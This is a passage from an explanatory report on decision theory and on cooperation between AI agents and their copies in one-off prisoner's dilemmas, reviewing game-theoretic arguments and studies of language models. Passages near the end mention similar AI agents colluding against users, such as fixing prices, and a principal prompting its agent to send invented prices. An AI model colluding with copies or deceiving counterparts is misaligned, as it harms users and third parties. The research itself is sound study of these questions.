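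The correlation r is the first probability minus the second. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by 2r − 1, and EDT recommends it when r is at least 1/2. Lewis stated the condition in terms of the average of two probabilities, the probability that the choices match if the agent cooperates and the probability that they match if it defects. This average equals (1 + r)/2, so it must be at least 75 percent here, whereas with Lewis's own payoffs the threshold is 50.05 percent.

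Two models' choices can match often without being highly correlated. Suppose each model has learned to cooperate 95 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. Their choices match 90.5 percent of the time, but r is 0 because each is as likely to cooperate when the other defects as when the other cooperates. EDT then recommends defecting, even though the partner almost always cooperates.

Kindness and correlation can be sufficient together when neither is alone. An agent with both should cooperate when

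−1 + 2k + r(2 − k) ≥ 0.

The last term contains 2 − k because the other side's cooperation gives the agent 2 but takes 1 from the other side, a loss that a kind agent weights by k. With k = 0.3 and r = 0.25, the sum is just above zero.

Reciprocity depends on the other agent's prediction. That agent may reason quite differently but predict well, and be willing to cooperate only with agents it expects to cooperate, like the driver in Parfit's desert. If such a partner predicts correctly with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes, it cooperates with probability a towards a cooperator and 1 − a towards a defector. The difference, 2a − 1, must be at least one half for cooperation to be the better choice, so a must be at least 75 percent. If only 70 percent of partners follow this policy and the rest ignore their predictions, a must be at least about 86 percent. Under CDT, this is no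 reason to cooperate, because the partner has already made its prediction.

| Reason to cooperate | Condition | Does CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner may return | δ ≥ 1/2 | Yes |
| Later partners may know the record | q ≥ 1/2, given a long future | Yes |
| Kindness | k ≥ 1/2 | Yes |
| Correlation | r ≥ 1/2 | No |
| Reciprocity based on prediction | 2a − 1 ≥ 1/2 | No |

The threshold is the same each time because the agent always gives up 1 in return for a share of, or a chance at, a benefit of 2. If the agent gives up c to provide a benefit b, the threshold is c/b in every case, so a correlation of 0.1 is enough when the other side gains ten times what the agent gives up. But the probability δ concerns what will happen next, q concerns what later partners know, and r concerns what a choice indicates about another choice that it can't affect.

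### Copies among strangers

Although copying makes records less reliable, it makes the copies' choices more strongly correlated. Two instances with the same weights, prompt and input, and no randomness, will make the same choice, so r is 1.

In an anonymous room, though, an agent doesn't know whether it has met a copy. Suppose a fraction f of the visitors are copies whose choices have correlation r with its own, and the rest choose independently. Its choice is then evidence only about the copies, so the condition becomes

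fr ≥ 1/2.

If 40 percent of visitors are copies and r is 0.8, their product fr is 0.32, and under EDT the agent should defect against everyone. Even with perfect correlation, at least half the visitors would have to be copies for EDT to favor cooperation.

Attestation can help by letting each agent prove which configuration it runs, so that copies can recognise each other. The condition for cooperation between copies is then again r ≥ 1/2. With r at 0.8, they cooperate with each other and defect against strangers. In two out of every five encounters, each copy then earns about 1 instead of 0. The proof needn't reveal the principal or any past conduct, so the encounter can stay unrecorded.

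Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which weakens the correlation even between exact copies. If an agent knows that its model cooperates half the time in this situation, its choice and its copy's are independent, and r is 0. The correlation comes from not knowing the rate. Suppose the agent thinks the rate is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent. Its own cooperation is then evidence for the higher rate. The probability that its copy cooperates is 0.82 if the agent cooperates and 0.18 if it defects, so r is 0.64. If the possible rates are 70 and 30 percent, r is only 0.16. A published record of how often the model cooperates in such encounters would reveal the rate and bring r close to 0, which can remove the evidential reason to cooperate with copies.

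Prompts lower r further. Suppose the shared weights determine each instance's choice with probability w, and otherwise its own prompt does, independently of the other instance's. The weights then determine both choices with probability w², so r equals w². For r to reach 1/2, the weights would have to determine at least 71 percent of each instance's choices, which is a demanding requirement for models whose behavior changes sharply with their persona.

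The prompts may also give the instances different problems to think about. If one instance's prompt mentions that its partner may be a copy, that instance may work through the argument about twins. An instance that knows nothing about its partner never considers the argument, so the first instance can infer little from its own conclusion about what the second will do.

Weak correlation could still matter to an agent that cares a little about strangers. Suppose instances of its model are in N other encounters like this one, and its choice has a correlation r with each of theirs. If the people involved gain 1 in total whenever one of those instances cooperates, and the agent values that gain at k, the expected benefit from the other encounters is Nrk. With r at 0.05 and k at 0.01, this is more than the 1 the agent gives up by cooperating if N is above 2,000. This argument is purely evidential,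 and nobody has a reliable way to estimate r across thousands of agents with different prompts.

### Is the argument from twins a fallacy?

Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) deny that correlation is a reason to cooperate. A technician on the bicycle maker's side who could see what the other agent was about to send would know more than her own agent does. Whatever she saw, she would hope her agent defects, because defecting yields 1 more in either case.

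An EDT agent would also defect if it could see what she sees, because its choice would no longer be evidence of anything unknown. The two theories disagree only about what an agent should do when it can't see this. Lewis granted that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner are right to expect cooperation in return. He would still defect, because his choice would not change his partner's.

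Binmore calls the argument from twins a fallacy. In the version he attacks, two rational people facing the same problem must choose alike, and since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each should cooperate. In a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he credits this argument to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport. It resembles a question he remembers from his mother, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", which he silently answered as a child by thinking that he wasn't everybody (Binmore, 2015, *Why all the fuss?*).

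Binmore's main objection is that the argument assumes Bob will do whatever Alice does. Bob is rational, and only one of his two options is rational, so he will take that one even if Alice takes the other. If something did tie their choices together, they wouldn't be choosing independently and so wouldn't be playing a prisoner's dilemma. He accepts the argument when genes determine identical twins' behaviour, but says this is a game with only one player.

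The dispute over what to call the game matters little, because two copies in a chat room still have to choose. Binmore's point about Bob is stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob are different programs, and that rational principles recommend defecting. If Alice cooperates, she has made a mistake, and we have no reason to expect Bob to make the same one. But if they run the same code on the same input, whatever led Alice to cooperate will also lead Bob to cooperate. Binmore's objection therefore works against people who infer that two players' choices are correlated because both are rational, but it doesn't apply to exact copies.

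Binmore makes the same objection about elections. Some people argue that a voter should count the 10,000 others who think as she does, and he answers that her staying at home won't cause them to do so. That is consistent with EDT, which treats her staying at home as evidence that many of them are doing the same, not as the cause.

Binmore also thinks that Newcomb's problem contradicts itself, because it requires Alice to choose after Bob, Bob to know her choice, and Alice to have more than one option. Lewis's version avoids this because its predictor can be unreliable and can even predict after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect the prediction. Binmore replies that even with an imperfect predictor, it is never best to choose an option that does worse in every case, which brings the dispute back to the technician.

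### Hofstadter's twenty friends

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) defends cooperation between people who share nothing but their ability to reason. Hofstadter compared the prisoner's dilemma to dividing 507 by 13. Two children in distant counties will both get 39, though neither affects the other. If one child first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the other child's answer is, without imagining that her correction changed it. Likewise, if reasoning determines an answer to the dilemma, every rational player will reach it, and they will all prefer the answer that is better when everybody gives it. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on each other to do so.

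He tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, which he used in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Fourteen players defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that everybody thought as he did. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate, and calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own mind to predict the others' choices but then treated his own final choice as independent of theirs.

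The argument is valid if reasoning dictates a single answer and everyone will find it. Hofstadter's friends didn't all find the same answer, and fourteen of them defected. If one of the fourteen had switched to cooperating alone, he would have received $18 instead of $43. Several cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another was concerned about his reputation because a magazine might report that he had defected.

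Hofstadter also described how doubt can spread among people who think alike. Suppose each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100, or not press it and receive $1,000 if nobody else presses either. Someone who feels slightly tempted to press may realise that the other nineteen probably feel the same. The $1,000 then looks less certain, which strengthens the temptation, and everybody may end up pressing. Copies of an agent would share such doubts as fully as they shared any reason to cooperate.

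Other philosophers have argued that one copy's choice is more than evidence of what another copy will do. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone, his double is certain to throw one too, and he called this "quasi-causing" the second throw. He admitted that this isn't true causation but thought it was just as good a way to make sure something gets done.

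Functional decision theory takes a related approach. Theories of this kind treat an agent as choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*). That output determines what both twins do, so the agent should cooperate.

People often turn to functional decision theory to avoid a problem with evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose a gene causes both a liking for coffee and a disease, and coffee itself is harmless. Refusing coffee would be evidence of not having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend refusing it, though this protects nobody. Functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusing, because the gene isn't a copy of anyone's reasoning. For AI agents, it is hard to say when two instances run the same procedure. Exact copies with the same input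 clearly do, but the theory needs a further account of instances with different prompts.

### An agent that may be a simulation

Even causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend cooperating if an agent can't tell whether it is the real player or a simulation run to predict the real player. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated chooser who takes only one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, while a real chooser who does the same gives up the $1,000 in the other box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a chooser who thinks both possibilities are equally likely expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box instead of two.

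In the chat room, suppose the other agent runs a copy of the bicycle maker's agent with the same prompt, then does whatever the copy does. The agent reading the prompt has probability s of being the copy. If it is the copy, cooperating causes the other agent to send a real list, which is worth 2 to the bicycle maker. If it is the original, cooperating lowers the bicycle maker's payoff by 1. CDT therefore recommends cooperating when 2s ≥ 1 − s, or s ≥ 1/3. With one copy and one original, s is 1/2 and cooperating gains 0.5 on average.

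This reasoning works only if the simulated agent cares about the real bicycle maker's money and nothing in the agent's context reveals whether it is simulated or real.

When two ordinary copies face each other, by contrast, an agent has no causal reason to cooperate, even if it has forgotten which player it is. It knows that defecting saves its own side 1 and doesn't affect the other's choice. It would have a causal reason only if it wanted a particular side to do well and thought it might be acting for the opposite side.

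Cooper and colleagues consider extending the argument to anything whose choices depend on the agent's, whether or not anyone runs a simulation. They point out that the argument would fail for twins with differently coloured shoes, because each could tell which twin she was. They therefore let an agent give some probability to being in a position where it would see something other than what it actually sees. That is hard to accept for an instance whose prompt names the bicycle maker.

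Given this assumption, they prove that if the other's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT permits the policy that would have looked best in advance, though it may permit others as well. In one example, CDT permits cooperating about 88 percent of the time, about 36 percent of the time, or never. By their formula, these policies are worth about 2.19, 1.68 and 2.08 respectively, so CDT permits both the best possible policy and the worst.

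### Programs that read each other's code

An agent doesn't need to guess as much about how its partner reasons if it can read the partner's code. Suppose each principal submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, each gets 1. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the principal who switched gets at most 0. Both therefore have a causal reason to submit it, because the other program will read what they submit.

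*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two versions of CliqueBot with trivial differences defect against each other. A program could avoid this by simulating its partner instead, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues use proofs to avoid this. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

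1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. If B has a proof, A is true for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove that a statement is true provided it has a proof, then it can prove the statement. "A and B" therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

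The programs can be in different languages and can limit the length of the proofs they search for, as long as the limit is high enough. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 2 instead of 1. A stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this defection with the example of a cold virus. A virus that doesn't make its host sicker is in a sense cooperating, but nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return.

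No program does best against every partner, because somebody can always write a partner that punishes that particular program. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results don't yet show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas, because the results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations. Language models add another obstacle, because nobody knows how to prove from a model's billions of weights what it will do in a given conversation.

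Binmore's objection to the "transparent disposition fallacy" seems to apply here. The fallacy is to suppose that people can commit in advance to a way of playing and that others can see the commitment. If both were true, he says, it would be rational to commit to cooperating only with those who have made the same commitment. But the players would then be in a game about which commitment to make, not a prisoner's dilemma. He doubts that people have the willpower to keep such a commitment or faces that reveal it. Software comes closer to meeting both conditions, since a principal can fix a program before the encounter and use attestation to show that it is running.

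### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may not need to see each other's full code to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study principals whose agents see only a single number measuring how differently the two agents make the decision. In their simplest example, each principal picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

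If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more, the gap rises to 0.1. Its agent then cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80 percent of the time. The other agent cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90 percent of the time. Under the payoff table, the principal saves 0.2 × 1 and loses 0.1 × 2, so it breaks even.

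The other agent's cooperation falls by half as much as the principal's own, the same ratio as in the correlation condition. If the benefit of cooperation were 3 instead of 2, the principal would lose 0.3 to save 0.2, and both principals would strictly prefer to keep their thresholds at 1. Here the link between the choices is causal from the principals' point of view, because changing one policy changes what the other agent sees. This is therefore a valid reason to cooperate under CDT, and the principals can ignore the dispute about twins.

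Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for games like the prisoner's dilemma and measures of similarity that meet a few natural conditions, any equilibrium that is best for both players gives them equal payoffs. Agents that can read all of each other's code may instead end up in equilibria that favour one of them.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. The two networks took turns adapting to each other. Starting from random settings, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random opponents. After this training the networks cooperated almost fully, but they unlearned part of that cooperation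 while adapting to each other. They settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77.

This approach works only if the number measures each agent's prompt as well as its weights. Suppose two agents in the chat room can prove only that they share the same weights, and each cooperates with anyone who does. A principal could then keep the weights but add a line to its agent's prompt telling it to send invented prices. The proof would still succeed, the other agent would send a real list, and the principal would get 2 instead of 1. Every principal would therefore have a reason to add that line.

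## What language models do when they face a copy or a similar agent

When two self-interested copies meet in an anonymous chat room, the correlation between their choices may be their only remaining reason to cooperate. It counts as a reason under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. Language models learn from text containing both arguments, so we can't predict from theory alone which one they will act on. Since 2025, several research groups have told models that their partner resembles them and recorded how the models behaved, mostly in short games played for points.

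### Cooperation that rises with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues put nine models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the payoff table, which leaves every comparison the same. The prompt included a similarity score, described as a measure of how alike the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and both agents could see it. The researchers raised the score from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and collected ten answers from each model at each step.

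The explanation of similarity was necessary because an earlier prompt gave only a percentage, which models interpreted differently. Some took it to mean a likeness in style or values, others the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others the chance that both answers came from the same distribution.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores changed this for most of them.

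| Model | What happened as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moved to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, then fell back to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
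| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Claude's peak of 70 percent is a rough figure because each step had only ten answers, but chance can't explain six models going from always defecting to always cooperating. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but described it as unavailable. Merely being told that somebody had assessed their similarity to the partner seems to have made them more willing to cooperate.

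### Where the threshold of one half comes from

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that fits much of this behaviour. Suppose both agents plan to act in the same way. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, neither agent can gain by switching while the other stays put. In a similarity equilibrium, neither can expect to gain by switching, assuming that the other will make the same switch with probability s, the similarity score, and otherwise stay put.

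- If both plan to defect, each gets 0. An agent that switches to cooperating expects 1 with probability s and −1 otherwise, or 2s − 1, which is more than 0 when s > 1/2.
- If both plan to cooperate, each gets 1. An agent that switches to defecting expects 0 with probability s and 2 otherwise, or 2(1 − s), which is more than 1 when s < 1/2.

Defection is therefore the only equilibrium when s is below 1/2, and cooperation is the only one when s is above 1/2. The threshold is the same as for the correlation r because the score plays the same role. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models behave and leave open whether models should behave that way.

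Most models may have waited for a score of 60 to 80 percent before cooperating because they were unsure what the score meant. In one printed answer, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy its choice with probability s and would otherwise defect, which gives the threshold of 1/2. In another, Claude assumed that the other agent would otherwise do the opposite. In that case, s is the chance that the two choices match, and it has to be above 75 percent to justify cooperating, as in Lewis's form of the condition. A score of 60 or 70 percent justifies cooperating on the first reading but not on the second.

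The models responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no real difference. Raising the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5, while keeping its cost at 1, lowers the predicted threshold to 20 percent, and a further increase lowers it to about 10 percent. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Gemini also switched to cooperation more sharply when it was allowed to reason for longer.

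The models also responded to other changes that shouldn't have affected them. When they were given the same scores as percentages of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0, and Claude always defected. In a public goods game with three players, the theoretical threshold is still 1/2, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

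At a similarity score of 100 percent, Claude reasoned that both agents think identically, that defecting is better whatever the other does, and that both will therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned the same way. An agent that can predict that its partner will reach the same conclusion still has to choose between cooperating and defecting. Two copies that both accept the argument for defecting will be perfectly similar and get 0 each.

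### Scores made of noise

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* assumed that a credible measure of difference exists. In practice, someone has to produce that measure, and it must be relevant to the choice the agents face. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where their scores supposedly came from. The sources included expert science questions, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and, as controls, sequences of coin tosses and die rolls.

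The source of the similarity score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement between coin tosses or die rolls means nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 percent. Gemini and Claude cooperated much the same whether or not the score was random. People can also be swayed by meaningless similarities. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

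The researchers then used two methods to compute real similarity scores for the five models from four tests. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. Most scores fell between 62 and 99 percent, except for agreement rates on a very hard knowledge exam. The models then played each other, seeing only the score. The table gives their average payoffs, converted to the usual scale on which mutual cooperation gives each player 1.

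| Test behind the score | Agreement rate | The model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge exam | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Models that read only each other's explanations on the personality questionnaire did best, with 0.80. Kundu and colleagues rank this alongside contracts in *CoopEval*, but they seem to compare their prisoner's dilemma results with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts did slightly better than 0.80. Reputation reached at most 0.41 in that game, so similarity scores can still beat it by a wide margin, though the two studies used different models.

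A high average can also hide exploitation. GPT 5.4 mini had defected at every score. If it kept doing so and the other four models always cooperated, the average would be exactly 0.80. GPT would get 2 from each of the others, and each of them would lose 1 to a partner they had judged similar.

Similarity is therefore a poor substitute for reputation unless someone trustworthy measures it. A cheat in the chat room could attach a score of 95 percent to its messages, and an agent that accepts scores from coin tosses is unlikely to check the source. Even a genuine score for how closely two models' moral opinions match may be a poor guide to whether both will send real freight prices. A reliable tester could measure that directly and publish the results, but agents would then be relying on a record again, and on attestation that the partner is running the configuration in that record. The score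 could still replace a stake in future dealings, because an agent that accepts evidential reasons can cooperate without one.

### Judging similarity from a partner's past

An agent might also work out for itself how similar its partner is. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. Kundu and colleagues say these agents infer similarity from the history of play available at their final decision.

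Meulemans and colleagues model an agent that predicts its own future actions along with everything else, whereas classical game theory treats an agent's decision as separate from the world it predicts. The agent is uncertain about its own decision-making algorithm, so when it leans towards cooperating, it learns something about that algorithm and about any partner that seems to run a similar one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, proves that in repeated games such agents approach an equilibrium that accounts for these similarities.

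Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its partner is a twin that always makes the same move. Otherwise, the partner is an unrelated program whose moves match the agent's half the time by luck. After two matching moves, the chance of a twin rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50 percent. After three, it is about 67 percent. If cooperating gains a net 1 with a twin and loses a net 1 otherwise, an evidential reasoner should cooperate from the third match onwards.

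In this example, past conduct supports cooperation because it shows the agent what kind of partner it has met, not because a cheat would lose business. This could work even in the last round. But someone has to keep a record of the right partner's conduct, which is impossible in the anonymous chat room. A patient cheat could also imitate a twin for three rounds and defect in the fourth.

### Shared reasoning and shared names

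*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) tested whether models respond to a partner being a copy or only to the expectation that it will make the same choice. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The apparent self-recognition was therefore a response to expected correlation. An evidential reasoner should behave this way, although the models differed a great deal in other respects and some reacted in opposite ways to an identical instruction to be rational.

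When researchers give a model only its partner's name, the results are much less orderly. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed lowered the giver's payoff by 0.2 and raised the other player's by 0.8. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. In half the games, the prompt falsely stated that the opponent was the same model as the player, and in the rest it mentioned only another AI agent.

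Long and Teplica also told some players to put collective welfare first and others to put their own payoff first, and gave the rest neither instruction. They later repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without reminding the models of the rules and the opponent's name every round or asking for reasons before each contribution. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing against itself, for pairs in which both players were instructed the same way.

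| Model | Original prompts, collective | Original prompts, selfish | Reworded prompts, collective | Reworded prompts, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

With the original prompts, all four selfish models became more generous and all four collective models became less generous. Perhaps each model thought its copy was more likely to share its abilities than its instructions, but the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, so we can't tell from their written reasons. The constant reminders may also have made them suspicious. In one game, Sonnet 4 noted that it had received its seventh reminder and complained of a competitive framing. With the reworded prompts, most of the effect disappeared and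 some of it reversed.

In a third experiment, the models actually played against themselves, in groups of four. When told this, collective Sonnet 4 players and selfish Qwen3 players contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round. Selfish Llama 4 players began to defect earlier, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Because the games were repeated, concern about later rounds may explain some of the cooperation in both conditions. On this evidence, a model's name is a weak and unstable signal.

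In larger groups, names can reduce cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote members out until only a few remained. Each agent voted every round and sent a message to two others. All agents shared the group's goal, and none gained by favouring its own model family.

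The researchers measured how closely the agents' patterns of agreement followed family lines, on a scale where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. When no agent could see a family label, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels visible, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the exclusion game. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false labels. Factions also formed around arbitrary colours. Groups with visible labels needed on average 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent.

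This doesn't show that models are loyal to their own kind. The agents had to converge on somebody, and a shared label is an obvious choice when there is no other basis for choosing. The games also gave no one a way to profit by cheating. But the results suggest a risk in letting copies recognise each other by attestation, since the same information could split a market into camps. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family labels from the agents while the coordinating system keeps a record of them. A marketplace that did this could still trace an agent that cheated.

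### When copies need to do different things

Similarity is useful when both agents need to make the same choice, but it can hurt when they need to make different ones. Suppose two delivery robots arrive at a building with two narrow doors and will block each other if they pick the same one. They succeed half the time if each tosses a coin, but never if both run the same program and it always picks the left door.

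In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of 13 models in about 53,000 one-off games of various kinds. The players couldn't communicate. In the prompt, the researchers told each player that it should maximise its own reward and that the others were running the same model. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy.

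In five of the seven types of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1. In four types, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Most of the 11 smaller, open-weights models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the payoff table, a score of 0.5 would mean that the copies cooperated half the time.

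Several of the smaller models did well in games where the players had to choose the same action, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. The two larger models did much better at choosing different actions. Because of the cost, the researchers tested only the smaller models in teams. With four to six agents and three possible actions, nearly all of these models did worse than the equilibrium.

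Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that it faced copies, so we can't tell from the scores how much that information helped. A model that cooperates with everyone would score just as well in the prisoner's dilemma. The failures are more informative because they fit the example of the robots. Kundu and colleagues found the reverse effect in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. At a similarity of 0 percent, Gemma always drove straight, which makes sense if it can rely on a completely different driver to swerve.

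### Training a model against its own copies

Capable models tend to favour theories that recommend cooperating with a copy. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory all 100 times they were asked for the correct decision theory. But the note's main experiment shows that further training can push a model the other way.

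The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 on 32 disguised twin prisoner's dilemmas. In one, two vendors at a fair each had to choose between holding the standard price and slashing it, and the prompt described the other vendor as the same model reading the same text. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

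A group of four answers is enough to show the effect.

| Answers in the group | Grade of a cooperator | Grade of a defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperate | 1 | – | 1 |
| 3 cooperate, 1 defects | 0.33 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 cooperate, 2 defect | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 cooperates, 3 defect | −1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 defect | – | 0 | 0 |

With three cooperators and one defector, the defector gets 2 from each of the others, while each cooperator gets 1 twice and −1 once. The defector's average payoff is 1.25 above the group's, and each cooperator's is about 0.42 below it. Defectors score above average in every mixed group, so training makes defection steadily more common, even though the group's average payoff falls from 1 to 0. Comparing whole groups would have made cooperation more common, since the more cooperative group always has the higher average.

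In sample answers from the start of training and halfway through, Kimi chose to hold the price in the prompt about the fair. After 70 steps, it noted that the other vendor was a copy, argued that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did, and did so.

The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. Kimi named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from matching only EDT to matching only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards. But the new answer evidently depended on how the researchers phrased the question, because Kimi still never answered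 yes when they asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where functional decision theory is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

Defection was arguably the right answer in this training set-up, even for someone who would cooperate with a twin. An answer gained only if it scored above its group's average. If all the answers cooperate or all defect, none beats the average, so mutual cooperation has no advantage over mutual defection and there is no dilemma. A supporter of functional decision theory could therefore defect here and still cooperate with a copy when playing for money. But the prompts described points rather than a contest, and Kimi went on to favour CDT in questions unrelated to its grades.

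The effect may be more general. One argument, discussed on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that reinforcement learning encourages CDT because it picks actions at random given the model's current policy. Such actions are normally uncorrelated with the rest of the environment, so only what they cause matters. One participant doubted that the connection is fundamental and raised a twin prisoner's dilemma as a possible exception. Kimi's 16 answers came from the same weights, but the grading scored each one as if the other 15 were fixed, so an answer got no credit for what it implied about the others.

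The experiment was designed to make the effect easy to observe, and the note considers it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on such obvious twin dilemmas. It expects weaker pressure from ordinary training with several agents, though there may be far more of that training, and says developers could perhaps counteract the pressure.

More cooperation between copies isn't always desirable. When the two stalls both hold their prices, customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. A developer might reasonably want its agents to keep promises to each other but not to fix prices together, and a general preference for EDT or CDT won't separate the two.

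### From stated reasons to real conduct

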